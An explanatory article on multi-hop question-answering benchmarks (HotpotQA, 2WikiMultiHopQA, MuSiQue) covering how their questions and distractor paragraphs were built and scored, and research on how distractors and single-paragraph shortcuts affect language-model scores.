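# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks and the effect of distractor paragraphs on language models

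## What a multi-hop question is and how answers are scored

Multi-hop question answering is a reading task in which a computer system must find and combine facts from two or more separate texts to answer a question. Researchers use it to test language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting text. The usual tests are three sets of English questions about Wikipedia paragraphs: HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2021). All three include more paragraphs than are needed to answer each question, and much research examines how the extra paragraphs affect a model's answers.

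*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the task with a question about a member of the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The question is which band he had played in earlier. A reader learns from a paragraph on Mother Love Bone that the frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the album's planned release. The reader then learns from a paragraph on "Return to Olympus", the only album by the band Malfunkshun, that Wood was that band's lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun. Each of these two steps is a hop. Andrew Wood is the bridge entity because the question doesn't name him and the reader must identify him in the first hop to make the second.

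In this example, the paragraph on "Return to Olympus" also mentions that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and that he died in 1990. Someone with only that paragraph could answer "Malfunkshun" with fair confidence and never check the part about "Apple". Researchers use the term "disconnected reasoning" for reaching the right answer without linking the facts that the question was meant to link.

The word "hop" has no settled meaning. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that in some datasets a hop leads from one document to another, and in others from one section of a long document to the next. Their formal definition starts from a question and a set of contexts, which may be paragraphs, sentences or whole documents. The system must return an answer if some subset of two or more contexts entails it, and must otherwise return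 "unanswerable". Read literally, this definition is too broad because it includes ordinary one-paragraph questions. If a single paragraph entails the answer, then that paragraph combined with any other also entails it.

In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) count the fewest dependent steps that validly lead to the answer. They call a question strictly multi-hop only if that number is at least two and no smaller self-contained part of the gold evidence entails the answer. They concede that nobody can verify this completely in practice, because a model may already know one of the facts and so need fewer hops than another model.

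*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats a hop as a reasoning step that relies on the output of an earlier step, which allows for longer questions. To answer what currency is used where Billy Giles died, one has to find the place (Belfast), then the part of the UK it is in (Northern Ireland), then the currency there (pound sterling). The steps don't have to form a single chain. Another *MuSiQue* question has two separate lookups, one leading to McDonald's and one to England, and a third that uses both answers to find when the first McDonald's in England opened.

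### Bridge questions and comparison questions

The Mother Love Bone question is a bridge question. A comparison question instead names both of the things to look up. One HotpotQA example is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The paragraph on LostAlone lists three musicians, the paragraph on Guster lists three founding members, and the answer is yes. Neither lookup depends on the other, so they can be done in either order before the final comparison.

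Some comparison questions need only one lookup. A reader who has only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Which band is from the UK, Iron Maiden or AC/DC?" Asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles, which is why Yang and colleagues included yes/no questions of this kind. When they sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand, 42 required identifying a bridge entity and then using it for a second lookup, and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 described an entity by several properties, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra".

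Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) further divide bridge questions into inference and compositional questions in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, the paper that introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA. In an inference question, one everyday relation stands for two. For example, to name the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, a reader must find the earl's father and then the father's father. A compositional question combines two relations that no single everyday relation covers, such as the founder of the company that distributed the film "La La Land". The dataset also has bridge-comparison questions, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Answering these requires finding two bridge entities and making a comparison, using four paragraphs.

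### What the model gets to read

A gold paragraph contains a fact needed for the intended reasoning, while a distractor paragraph is given to the model but not needed. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) gives examples from MuSiQue. One question asks for the county where the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born. One gold paragraph gives his home town as Eldon, Missouri, and the other places Eldon in Miller County. The distractors include a paragraph on the Minsk Region of Belarus. Another question, about a song by the singer of "Happy Pills", comes with a paragraph on the history of birth control, presumably because of the word "pills".

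Distractors differ in how closely they resemble the question or the gold paragraphs in topic or wording, and those with a close resemblance are called hard. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses three grades. Easy distractors repeat one filler passage about green grass and blue sky, random ones are arbitrary Wikipedia passages, and hard ones are passages that a keyword search returns for the question but that do not contain the answer.

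In the distractor setting, the model gets the gold paragraphs shuffled together with a fixed set of distractors. HotpotQA normally uses two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. Both gold paragraphs are always included, so the model has to identify them and combine their information but doesn't have to search for them. In the open-retrieval setting, which HotpotQA calls full wiki, the system gets only the question and must find the paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles.

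Some recent work uses a setting between these two. In *GRASP* (2026), a search agent (a model that issues its own queries) looks for evidence in a pool of the gold and distractor paragraphs from every validation question. Barati and colleagues count at most 73,700 paragraphs in the HotpotQA pool. A score on such a pool is weak evidence of how well a model searches all of Wikipedia, and it isn't comparable to scores from the ten-paragraph version either.

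Retrieval-augmented generation systems, which search for documents and then answer from them, face the same mixture in ordinary use because a search returns both helpful pages and pages that only look helpful. Gao and colleagues observe that these systems often gather more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, and that the retrieved text inevitably includes documents that are on topic but misleading.

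Two other conditions serve as reference points. In the gold-only condition, the model gets the question and only the gold paragraphs. In the closed-book condition, it gets the question and no paragraphs, so any right answer comes from memory or luck. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which studies questions that a single document can answer, reports a closed-book accuracy of 56.1% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. It also includes an "oracle" test, in which the model gets only the document that contains the answer. This oracle test would not work for multi-hop questions because the document with the answer may leave out a hop, so a gold-only test has to include every gold paragraph.

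A low closed-book score does not necessarily show that a model lacks the relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues removed all documents from MuSiQue questions, and their models, which had roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, each answered fewer than 2% correctly. They conclude that the models rely on the paragraphs rather than memory. But they also report that most of the models correctly replied "Unanswerable", and those models may only have been following their instructions.

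### Exact match and answer F1

The two standard scores for answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier benchmark of questions about single paragraphs. Both compare the model's reply with a reference answer, word by word, after the text is cleaned. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, cleans text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.

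Exact match (EM) is 1 if the cleaned reply and the cleaned reference are identical, and 0 if they are not. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers. If a word is repeated, its shared count is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. Word order does not affect the score.

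Suppose the reference is "Malfunkshun" and the model replies "the band Malfunkshun". Cleaning removes "the" and leaves two words, one of which is in the reference. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and EM is 0. The longer reply "The band was Malfunkshun" is just as correct but has an F1 of only 0.5. Yes/no questions get no partial credit, so if the reference is "yes" and the model replies "Yes, both had three members", both scores are 0. Both measures therefore depend on how briefly a model answers as well as on whether it is right.

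The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually out of 100. Answer F1 is never lower than EM on the same questions, because an exact match scores 1 on both and any other reply scores 0 on EM and at least 0 on F1.

### Supporting facts and joint scores

HotpotQA also labels evidence. The crowd workers who wrote the questions marked the sentences they had used, which are called supporting facts. For the Mother Love Bone question, they marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. Systems evaluated on this part of the task must return a list of sentences, and supporting-fact F1 is calculated like answer F1, with sentences in place of words.

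Joint F1 combines the two halves. For each question the script multiplies the answer precision by the supporting-fact precision, multiplies the two recalls in the same way, and then takes the harmonic mean of the products:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

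A system that replies "the band Malfunkshun" and returns three of the five marked sentences and no others has a supporting-fact precision of 1, recall of 0.6 and F1 of 0.75. Joint precision is answer precision times supporting-fact precision, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Joint recall is likewise 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so joint F1 is about 0.55. Multiplying the two F1 scores would have given 0.50, and Barati and colleagues warn against confusing this product with joint F1. Joint EM is 1 only when both the answer and the list of sentences are exactly right.

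Ho and colleagues add a third part to the joint score for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The system must also write out the reasoning path as triples, such as (7th Earl of Exeter, father, 6th Earl of Exeter), and joint precision and recall are each the product of three numbers. A joint F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is therefore not comparable with one on HotpotQA. Answer F1 is safer to compare across the two benchmarks, and it suits models that return only an answer.

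### The distractor gap

The distractor gap is a model's gold-only score minus its score with distractors, on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this difference as the cost of distraction. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, partly because it can be stated in two ways. The numbers below are invented.

| | Gold-only | With distractors | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
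| Model A | 80 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Model B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |

Model A loses more points, but model B loses a larger share of its score on clean input. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) gave models of different sizes false hints on multiple-choice tests. They measured the relative drop, reasoning that losing 5 points from 80 is a smaller loss (6.25%) than losing 5 points from 60 (8.33%).

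That is reasonable, but the relative drop swings widely when the gold-only score is low. A model that falls from 10 to 8 also shows a 20% drop, on a net loss of two questions in a hundred. Counting errors instead reverses the ranking again, since model A's errors rise by half, from 20 to 30, while model B's rise by 13%, from 60 to 68. A claim that large models withstand distractors better than small ones can depend on the choice of measure alone, so papers need to report both underlying scores.

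The gap is even harder to interpret when a model can answer some questions from memory. Suppose model B could answer 20 of the 100 questions closed-book. Then the gold paragraphs raised its score by 20 points and the distractors lowered it by 8, so it lost 40% of what it had gained from reading. The gap is also a net figure, so any questions that a model gets right only with the distractors present offset an equal number that it loses.

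Adding distractors makes the input longer and introduces paragraphs that compete with the gold ones. The score gap reflects both effects, so separating them requires holding the length fixed and varying only the kind of distractor.

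## How the three benchmarks and their distractor paragraphs were made

How strongly a distractor competes with the gold paragraphs depends on the collection it was retrieved from and the search query used to find it. The three benchmarks differ in these choices and in how their questions were made. Yang and colleagues paid people to write the questions in HotpotQA, Ho and colleagues generated 2WikiMultiHopQA from a database, and Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by joining existing questions that each need only one paragraph to answer.

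### HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues started from an October 2017 copy of the English Wikipedia. They worked with the opening paragraphs of articles because these tend to hold many facts worth asking about. They built a directed graph from all the hyperlinks in these paragraphs, with an edge from article A to article B if the opening paragraph of A links to B. A link usually means that the two subjects are related. For example, the link from Radiohead to Thom Yorke makes it possible to ask when the band's singer and songwriter was born.

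In pilot studies, the team showed workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, and most of those sets did not allow a meaningful multi-hop question. Paragraph pairs from linked articles worked better, though not always. Many articles link to a country they have little in common with, and workers struggled to ask anything sensible about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The team therefore limited the bridge entities to hand-picked pages. They drew on 591 categories of popular Wikipedia pages and tried sample pairs from each category by hand to see whether a multi-hop question was possible. For comparison questions, they chose 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and drew two entries at random from the same list.

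Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then received a linked pair about three times out of four and a comparison pair otherwise. Each worker read both paragraphs, wrote a question and its answer, and marked the supporting facts. Workers who wrote the most questions or wrote them fastest received bonuses. This produced 112,779 usable questions.

Some of these questions need only one paragraph, and Yang and colleagues tried to keep those out of the test sets. They sampled roughly three to ten questions from each of the most prolific workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions into a training subset called train-easy (18,089 questions). Because they filtered by worker, they could not catch single-hop questions from people who mostly wrote multi-hop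 ones. When they later classified 100 development and test questions by hand, they judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer.

The remaining 94,690 questions went through a second filter. The team trained a question-answering model of the best type then available using three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the questions, testing on the other third, and rotating the thirds. The 56,814 questions (60%) that the model answered correctly and with high confidence became train-medium. Of the 37,876 left over, 15,661 went into training, and the rest were split evenly into a development (validation) set and two test sets, each with 7,405 questions. The distractor and full-wiki settings have separate test sets because the distractor version reveals which paragraphs are gold.

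Every development and test question in HotpotQA is therefore one that a 2018 model got wrong or answered without confidence. These questions are no more likely than the others to need several hops. In samples that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, 93.3% of train-medium questions needed several hops, against 92.0% of development questions. The filter mostly removed questions that describe an entity by several properties, like the one about "The Cobra". Such questions made up 32% of the train-medium sample and 15% of the development sample. The filter probably also concentrated mistakes in the test sets, because models rarely match a wrong reference answer.

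To find distractors, the team used each question as a search query over Wikipedia and took eight paragraphs from the results. The search method, tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency), scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In its basic form:

weight of a term = times it occurs in the paragraph × log(number of paragraphs ÷ number of paragraphs that contain it)

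A paragraph's score is the sum of these weights over the terms it shares with the query. In the bigram version, pairs of neighbouring words also count as terms. To use invented counts, if Wikipedia has five million opening paragraphs, of which 50,000 contain "band" and 50 contain "love bone", then with base-10 logarithms one occurrence of "band" has a weight of 2 and one occurrence of "love bone" has a weight of 5. The top results for the Mother Love Bone question are therefore likely to be about that band and its records.

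These are hard distractors for the first hop. The second hop probably has fewer hard distractors, because the question doesn't contain the words "Andrew Wood" or "Malfunkshun", so a search for it is unlikely to return paragraphs about other singers' earlier bands. Yang and colleagues don't describe a step for removing retrieved paragraphs that happen to contain the answer. They shuffled the eight retrieved paragraphs with the two gold ones.

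### 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues wanted a record of the reasoning path behind every question, which the sentences marked by crowd workers don't fully provide. They used Wikidata, a collaborative database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata's entries correspond to Wikipedia articles, so the team could pair each triple with the summary at the top of an article. Their copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia, from around New Year 2020, had 5,950,475 entities in common.

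The questions come from templates, which are sentences with blanks for the names. For comparison questions, the team took all 17,456 from HotpotQA's training data, used software to replace the names with type labels, and wrote templates by hand from the results. They threw out any template whose questions could be answered from one paragraph. They also wrote the other templates by hand, including 799 for compositional questions and 62 for bridge-comparison questions.

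Inference questions also rely on 28 logical rules, each of which combines two relations into a third. For instance, if B is A's spouse and C is B's mother, then C is A's mother-in-law. The team took candidate rules from AMIE, a program that finds such patterns in databases, and checked them by hand. Twenty-four of the rules concern families and four concern academic life, including one that infers that a person studied at the university where their doctoral advisor works. This rule can fail because advisors change jobs, so the team confirmed its results in Wikidata before using them. They dropped an otherwise sound rule that derives nationality from the country of birth, because a paragraph about a person usually gives their nationality, which would make the question single-hop.

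To make a bridge question, the program starts from a random entity and follows two relations. One example is "Why did the founder of Versus die?", where Versus is a line of the fashion house Versace. The program keeps this question only if the paragraph on Versus mentions the founder, Gianni Versace, and the paragraph on him contains the answer. The Versus paragraph must not contain the answer, so that a model can't find it there alone. The program checks these conditions by matching names in the text, which doesn't establish that the sentence containing a name states the relation, so some wrong labels got through.

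The team also removed questions with more than one true answer, which is why inference questions are rare. For example, if Wikidata lists three children for someone, a question about "the grandchild" has no single answer.

| Type | Questions | Share | Gold paragraphs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | 45% | 2 | Why did the founder of Versus die? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | 30% | 2 | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? |
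| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | 21% | 4 | Do the directors of two named films come from the same country? |
| Inference | 7,478 | 4% | 2 | Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah? |

These total 192,606 questions. The answer is "yes" or "no" for 31.2% of them, compared with 6 in a sample of 100 from HotpotQA. The team balanced the two answers, so a system that always answered "yes" would be right on about 15% of the whole dataset.

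The split into training and test data again depended on a model, this time a single-hop model, meant for questions that one paragraph can answer. Ho and colleagues trained and tested it by five-fold cross-validation. It solved 154,878 questions, about 80% of the total, and these all went into training. They divided the rest into a hard training set, a development set and a test set of 12,576 questions each. A single-hop model's failure on a question is better evidence that the question needs several paragraphs than a failure by HotpotQA's baseline, which could read all of them. Still, the templates and text checks evidently did not stop a single-hop model from solving most of the dataset.

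The distractor search began as in HotpotQA, with the question as the query and bigram tf-idf as the method. This time the team retrieved 50 paragraphs and picked the highest-ranked ones whose subjects had the same entity types as the gold paragraphs. Most questions got eight distractors and bridge-comparison questions got six, so that every input had ten paragraphs. One gold paragraph for the Versus question is about a person, so the distractors should include paragraphs about other people, which may well mention how they died. Those paragraphs would be plausible alternatives at the second hop, although the query contains only the words of the question.

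### MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to prevent disconnected reasoning, and they explain the problem with a small calculation. Suppose a model answers any one hop correctly with probability p, and can get the last hop right without doing the earlier ones with probability r. If the hops are independent, the model completes all k hops with probability at most p^k, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r regardless of k. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, full reasoning is more likely to succeed than the shortcut on two-hop questions (0.81 against 0.7) but less likely on four-hop questions (0.66 against 0.7). Adding hops therefore doesn't prevent disconnected reasoning unless r is small, and much of the work of constructing MuSiQue went into reducing r.

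The team started with single-hop questions, each paired with an answer and a paragraph, from five datasets of English Wikipedia text: SQuAD, Natural Questions, the English part of MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Small error rates compound when questions are joined, so the team cleaned the collection first. They removed a question if none of five trained models produced any word of the reference answer, which suggested a labelling error. They also removed questions whose paragraph lacked the answer, or was shorter than 20 words or longer than 300.

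#### One question from start to finish

A copy of MuSiQue's training records on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes a question about the prime minister of Welton Irie's country of citizenship. Its two sub-questions are "Of what country is Welton Irie a citizen?" (Jamaica) and "who is the current prime minister of" that country (Andrew Holness).

Two single-hop questions could form a pair if the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. Here "Jamaica" answers the citizenship question and appears in the prime minister question. The final answer, Andrew Holness, could not appear in the citizenship question, and the two questions had to draw on different paragraphs. Software checked that "Jamaica" referred to the same thing in both places, partly by comparing the top Wikipedia search results for each mention.

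Trivedi and colleagues then applied a step they call disconnection filtering. They gave the citizenship question to two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, without any paragraph, and kept it only if the average answer F1 was below 0.5. They did this because a model that can give Irie's nationality without a paragraph can skip the first hop.

For the prime minister question they blanked out "Jamaica". They gave the models the remaining words, the paragraph about Holness, and nine other paragraphs that a keyword search had returned for the blanked question. If the models still answered "Andrew Holness", the second hop did not depend on the first, and the pair was dropped. A question passed if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25. It also passed with an F1 of up to 0.75 if the models did not consistently identify the correct supporting paragraph, presumably because their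 right answers were then partly luck.

Trivedi and colleagues give an example of a HotpotQA question that would have failed this test. It asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect". The ten paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the answer without working out who wrote "Armageddon in Retrospect". The filter kept 74.5% of the questions in the first position and 26.5% of those in the second.

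#### Longer questions

The surviving pairs work like links that the team could join into larger graphs. MuSiQue uses six shapes:

| Hops | Shape | Example | Answers along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chain | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| 3 | Chain | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
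| 3 | Two separate lookups lead to the last hop | When did the first McDonald's open in Horndean's country? | McDonald's, England → 1974 |
| 4 | Chain | When did Napoleon occupy the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died? (simplified) | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| 4 | Two separate lookups lead to a third, which leads to the last | How many Germans live in a former Portuguese colony in Aruba's continent? (simplified) | South America, Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
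| 4 | A two-step chain and a separate lookup lead to the last hop | When did the captors of Malakoff reach the region where Philipsburg is? (simplified) | Saint Martin → Caribbean; French → 1625 |

To keep a few popular entities from dominating the dataset, the team let each bridge entity appear in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100.

Crowd workers then turned each graph into one English question. The team tested 100 workers and hired 17. Before writing, workers checked that every bridge entity was the same thing in both places, and the team discarded the roughly 8% of graphs that failed. The data still includes the sub-questions, so studies can test each hop separately. Some recent papers, including *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, start from the finished questions. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) needed the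 sub-questions and found that 2,304 of the 6,404 in the validation set were in a shorthand such as "UHF >> distributed by". It used a language model to rewrite them as ordinary questions, such as "Which company distributed UHF?"

#### Keeping the training and test questions apart

A model can also do well by memorising answers that recur between training and test data. Trivedi and colleagues counted two questions as overlapping if they shared a single-hop question, a single-hop answer or a paragraph. They used a greedy search to choose the training set, removing questions until none overlapped with the validation and test sets. They also kept the overlap between the validation and test sets small. A model that saw the paragraphs but not the question reached an answer F1 of 69.5 with an ordinary random split and 3.4 with their split.

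The protection covers only MuSiQue's own training data. In the dataset's notes, Trivedi and colleagues warn that single-hop questions used in the validation and test sets may also appear in the training sets of SQuAD and the other four sources, and they published a list of the question numbers to avoid. A current language model may have been trained on those older datasets, and its users usually cannot exclude the listed questions.

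MuSiQue has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. Four-hop questions make up 6% of the training set but 17% of the 2,417 validation questions, so long questions have more weight in the average validation score than in the dataset as a whole.

#### The 20 paragraphs

Every MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are gold. To find the distractors, the team used a different kind of query from HotpotQA's and searched a different collection, made up only of the gold paragraphs of the cleaned single-hop questions. Each distractor is therefore a gold paragraph for some single-hop question. HotpotQA's distractors can look different from its gold paragraphs regardless of the question, and MuSiQue's experiments confirm that models exploit this.

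The query was the sub-questions joined together, with the intermediate answers removed. For the Welton Irie question, it contained the sub-question about his citizenship and the phrase "current prime minister of", with no country named. The first of the 20 paragraphs in the record is an article titled "Prime minister", about what the office is called in Russia, Ireland and Israel. The gold paragraphs are numbers 5 and 12, counting from 0. Leaving "Jamaica" out of the query favours paragraphs that fit the pattern of a hop but concern something else. Including it would have favoured paragraphs about Jamaica, and a reader might have guessed the country from how often it came up. The same method gave the question about Lloyd Dane's home county a distractor about the Minsk Region of Belarus.

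#### Unanswerable questions

MuSiQue-Full adds an unanswerable version of each question in MuSiQue-Ans, the dataset described so far, doubling the total to 49,628 questions. For each one, Trivedi and colleagues kept the question's wording, picked one of its sub-questions at random, and built a new set of paragraphs that does not contain that sub-question's answer.

The question in one unanswerable record in the Hugging Face copy is when the seventh spacecraft named after the planet where Samara Valles is was launched. One paragraph identifies the planet as Mars, but none gives the launch date of Mars 7. The first paragraph is about a football player's relatives named Samara. Another record, about where Charles Darwin studied, contains neither gold paragraph. Removing every paragraph that names Darwin would leave both out.

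A system tested on MuSiQue-Full has to decide whether the paragraphs are sufficient and answer the question if they are. If it misjudges either the answerable or the unanswerable version of a question, it scores zero for the pair. A system that guesses from the question alone will treat both versions alike and score zero, so scores on MuSiQue-Full are much lower than on MuSiQue-Ans, and the two sets of scores are not comparable.

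### The three datasets compared

The last row of this table comes from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which gives a count of the words in the original inputs for 1,300 sampled questions.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Validation questions | 7,405 | 12,576 | 2,417 |
| Origin of the questions | Crowd workers reading two paragraphs | Templates filled from Wikidata | Crowd workers joining single-hop questions |
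| Gold paragraphs | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Distractors | 8 | 8 or 6 | 16 to 18 |
| Filter for test questions | A 2018 reading model failed | A single-hop model failed | Models failed on masked sub-questions |
| Source of distractors | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, same entity types as the gold paragraphs | Gold paragraphs of single-hop questions |
| Search query | The question | The question | Sub-questions without the intermediate answers |
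| Median words in the input | 897 | 470 | 1,671 |

The figure of 470 words may be unreliable because the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample behind it has a median of four gold paragraphs, while more than half of the dataset's validation questions have only two.

A MuSiQue input is nearly twice as long as a HotpotQA input and has about twice as many distractors, which come from a different collection. If a model loses more points to distractors on MuSiQue, the reason could be any of these differences or the harder questions.

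### Altered versions with the same names

Researchers often change the paragraphs, the questions or both, and then report the results under the original names.

The most common replacements for the original inputs are probably those in *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts. *LongBench* takes 200 questions from each dataset and replaces the paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia passages around them. The gold passages go in first, distracting passages are added until the input reaches a maximum length, and then the passages are shuffled. The table lists the average lengths of these inputs beside the medians above. According to *Graph of Agents* (2025), the longest input in each dataset is just over 16,300 tokens, so the limit was evidently the same for all three.

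| | Original input, median words | LongBench input, average words | LongBench longest input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 897 | 9,151 | 16,322 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 470 | 4,887 | 16,319 |
| MuSiQue | 1,671 | 11,214 | 16,335 |

The inputs are roughly seven to ten times as long. The gold text changed along with the distractors, because each gold paragraph is now part of a longer, mostly irrelevant passage. The extra text can also make the original checks unreliable. Ho and colleagues made sure that the summary of the first article did not contain the answer, but did not check the rest of the article.

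The small sample is another limitation. With 200 questions, the standard error of an exact-match score near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. *LongRAG* (2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation, is one of the studies that use these 200-question versions. It says so clearly in its description of the data, but a reader who sees only "HotpotQA" above a column of scores could easily miss it.

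*Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) extends HotpotQA inputs to 128,000 tokens. The added text consists of full articles and the articles reached by following their links for up to two steps. Distractors chosen by links are related in subject to the gold articles but need not share any words with the question. The paper uses only hard bridge questions with at least three supporting facts, so its 600 test questions include no comparison questions, which made up about a quarter of the original dataset.

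Other studies keep the inputs short but change which paragraphs they include. Zhang and colleagues cut MuSiQue to 1,246 two-hop questions with two gold paragraphs and 16 distractors each. With 18 paragraphs per question, they could divide the input into three equal blocks and control which block held the gold paragraphs. Their main results exclude three- and four-hop questions, which make up almost half of the validation set and which they tested separately.

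*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) combines gold paragraphs from all three datasets, random documents from other questions, and passages written by a large language model into training contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some of the written passages follow part of the correct chain, using the same entities or relations, and then lead to a wrong conclusion. The recipe excludes distractors that contain the right answer or make the question ambiguous. It also excludes questions that a 30-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none, so the 6,000 that remain are of middling difficulty for that model.

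Pooling paragraphs from many questions into one collection, as in *GRASP*, changes the task. Some of a question's distractors are then other questions' gold paragraphs, and the system may fail to retrieve the question's own gold paragraphs. The size of the pool depends on which splits it includes. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) pools the validation data, which gives about 26,300 documents for MuSiQue and 56,700 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The MuSiQue pool in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) has about 84,000 paragraphs because it includes training data. The same paper uses 5.2 million Wikipedia articles for HotpotQA, so its MuSiQue and HotpotQA scores come from searches of very different difficulty.

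Bänziger and colleagues also changed the questions. They kept only those with a single chain of hops, 2,066 from MuSiQue and 6,785 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, then gave the system both ends of the chain and asked it to find the entities in between. For example, a question about Welton Irie's prime minister would become a question about how Welton Irie and Andrew Holness are related.

The distinction between gold and distractor paragraphs is also less reliable in a pool, because another article may state the same fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* used a language model to judge whether retrieved passages answered each MuSiQue sub-question. The search missed the gold paragraph for 3,129 hops, and for 468 of these (15%) the model judged that another retrieved passage contained the answer. A retrieval score based only on gold paragraphs would count all 468 as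 failures.

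## Tests of whether the questions need more than one paragraph

The makers of a question choose its gold paragraphs, but a reader may not need all of them to answer it. Researchers test this by removing part of the input so that the intended reasoning is impossible, then measuring how much the score drops. Some tests give the system one paragraph at a time, and others give it only the question or only the paragraphs. If a system that can't combine paragraphs scores about as well as one that can, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

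### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran this test on HotpotQA with BERT, a language model from 2018. Their model reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Because it reads the paragraphs separately, the model can't use a bridge entity from one to find the answer in another.

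This model reached an answer F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting. The best system on HotpotQA's public leaderboard at the time had 69.76, and the baseline of Yang and colleagues, which could read all ten paragraphs, had about 59. In the open-retrieval setting the single-paragraph model scored only 38.40. (The running text of the paper gives 38.06, but its results table has that figure for a different system, QFE.)

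About half of this drop occurred because the search missed gold paragraphs. The model scored 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs per question, and 53.12 when Min and colleagues added the two gold paragraphs. A model that never combines paragraphs could therefore still get more than half of the points when choosing among about 500 paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, did a similar test with single sentences. Their models scored each sentence against the question on its own, and a question counted as solved if the top-scoring sentence contained the reference answer. A simple model solved 45.4% of HotpotQA questions this way and a stronger one solved 57.2%, compared with 5.4% for choosing a sentence at random. One question is about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended reasoning goes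 from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about the group shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without the first step. These percentages probably overestimate how many questions a model could answer in a single hop, since finding the right sentence is easier than picking the answer out of it.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues got an F1 of 55.9 from a single-hop BERT model, against 64.6 for the same kind of model on HotpotQA. They took the 8.7-point gap as a sign that many of the dataset's questions need several hops. However, the development and test sets contain only questions that a single-hop model had already failed, which biases the comparison in favour of 2WikiMultiHopQA. Over the whole dataset, that model averaged 86.7 in cross-validation. Even 55.9 is surprisingly high for questions selected this way. Guessing may account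 for part of it, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, and a model that guesses wrong once has an even chance of being right the next time.

### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA bridge questions and their distractors by hand and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. In 35 cases the distractors were too weak. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell". Only one actress in the ten paragraphs has held a government position, so a reader can answer without using the film. Another 26 questions contained more information than a reader needs, such as two descriptions of an industrialist when his company's name is enough to identify him. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and the last four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

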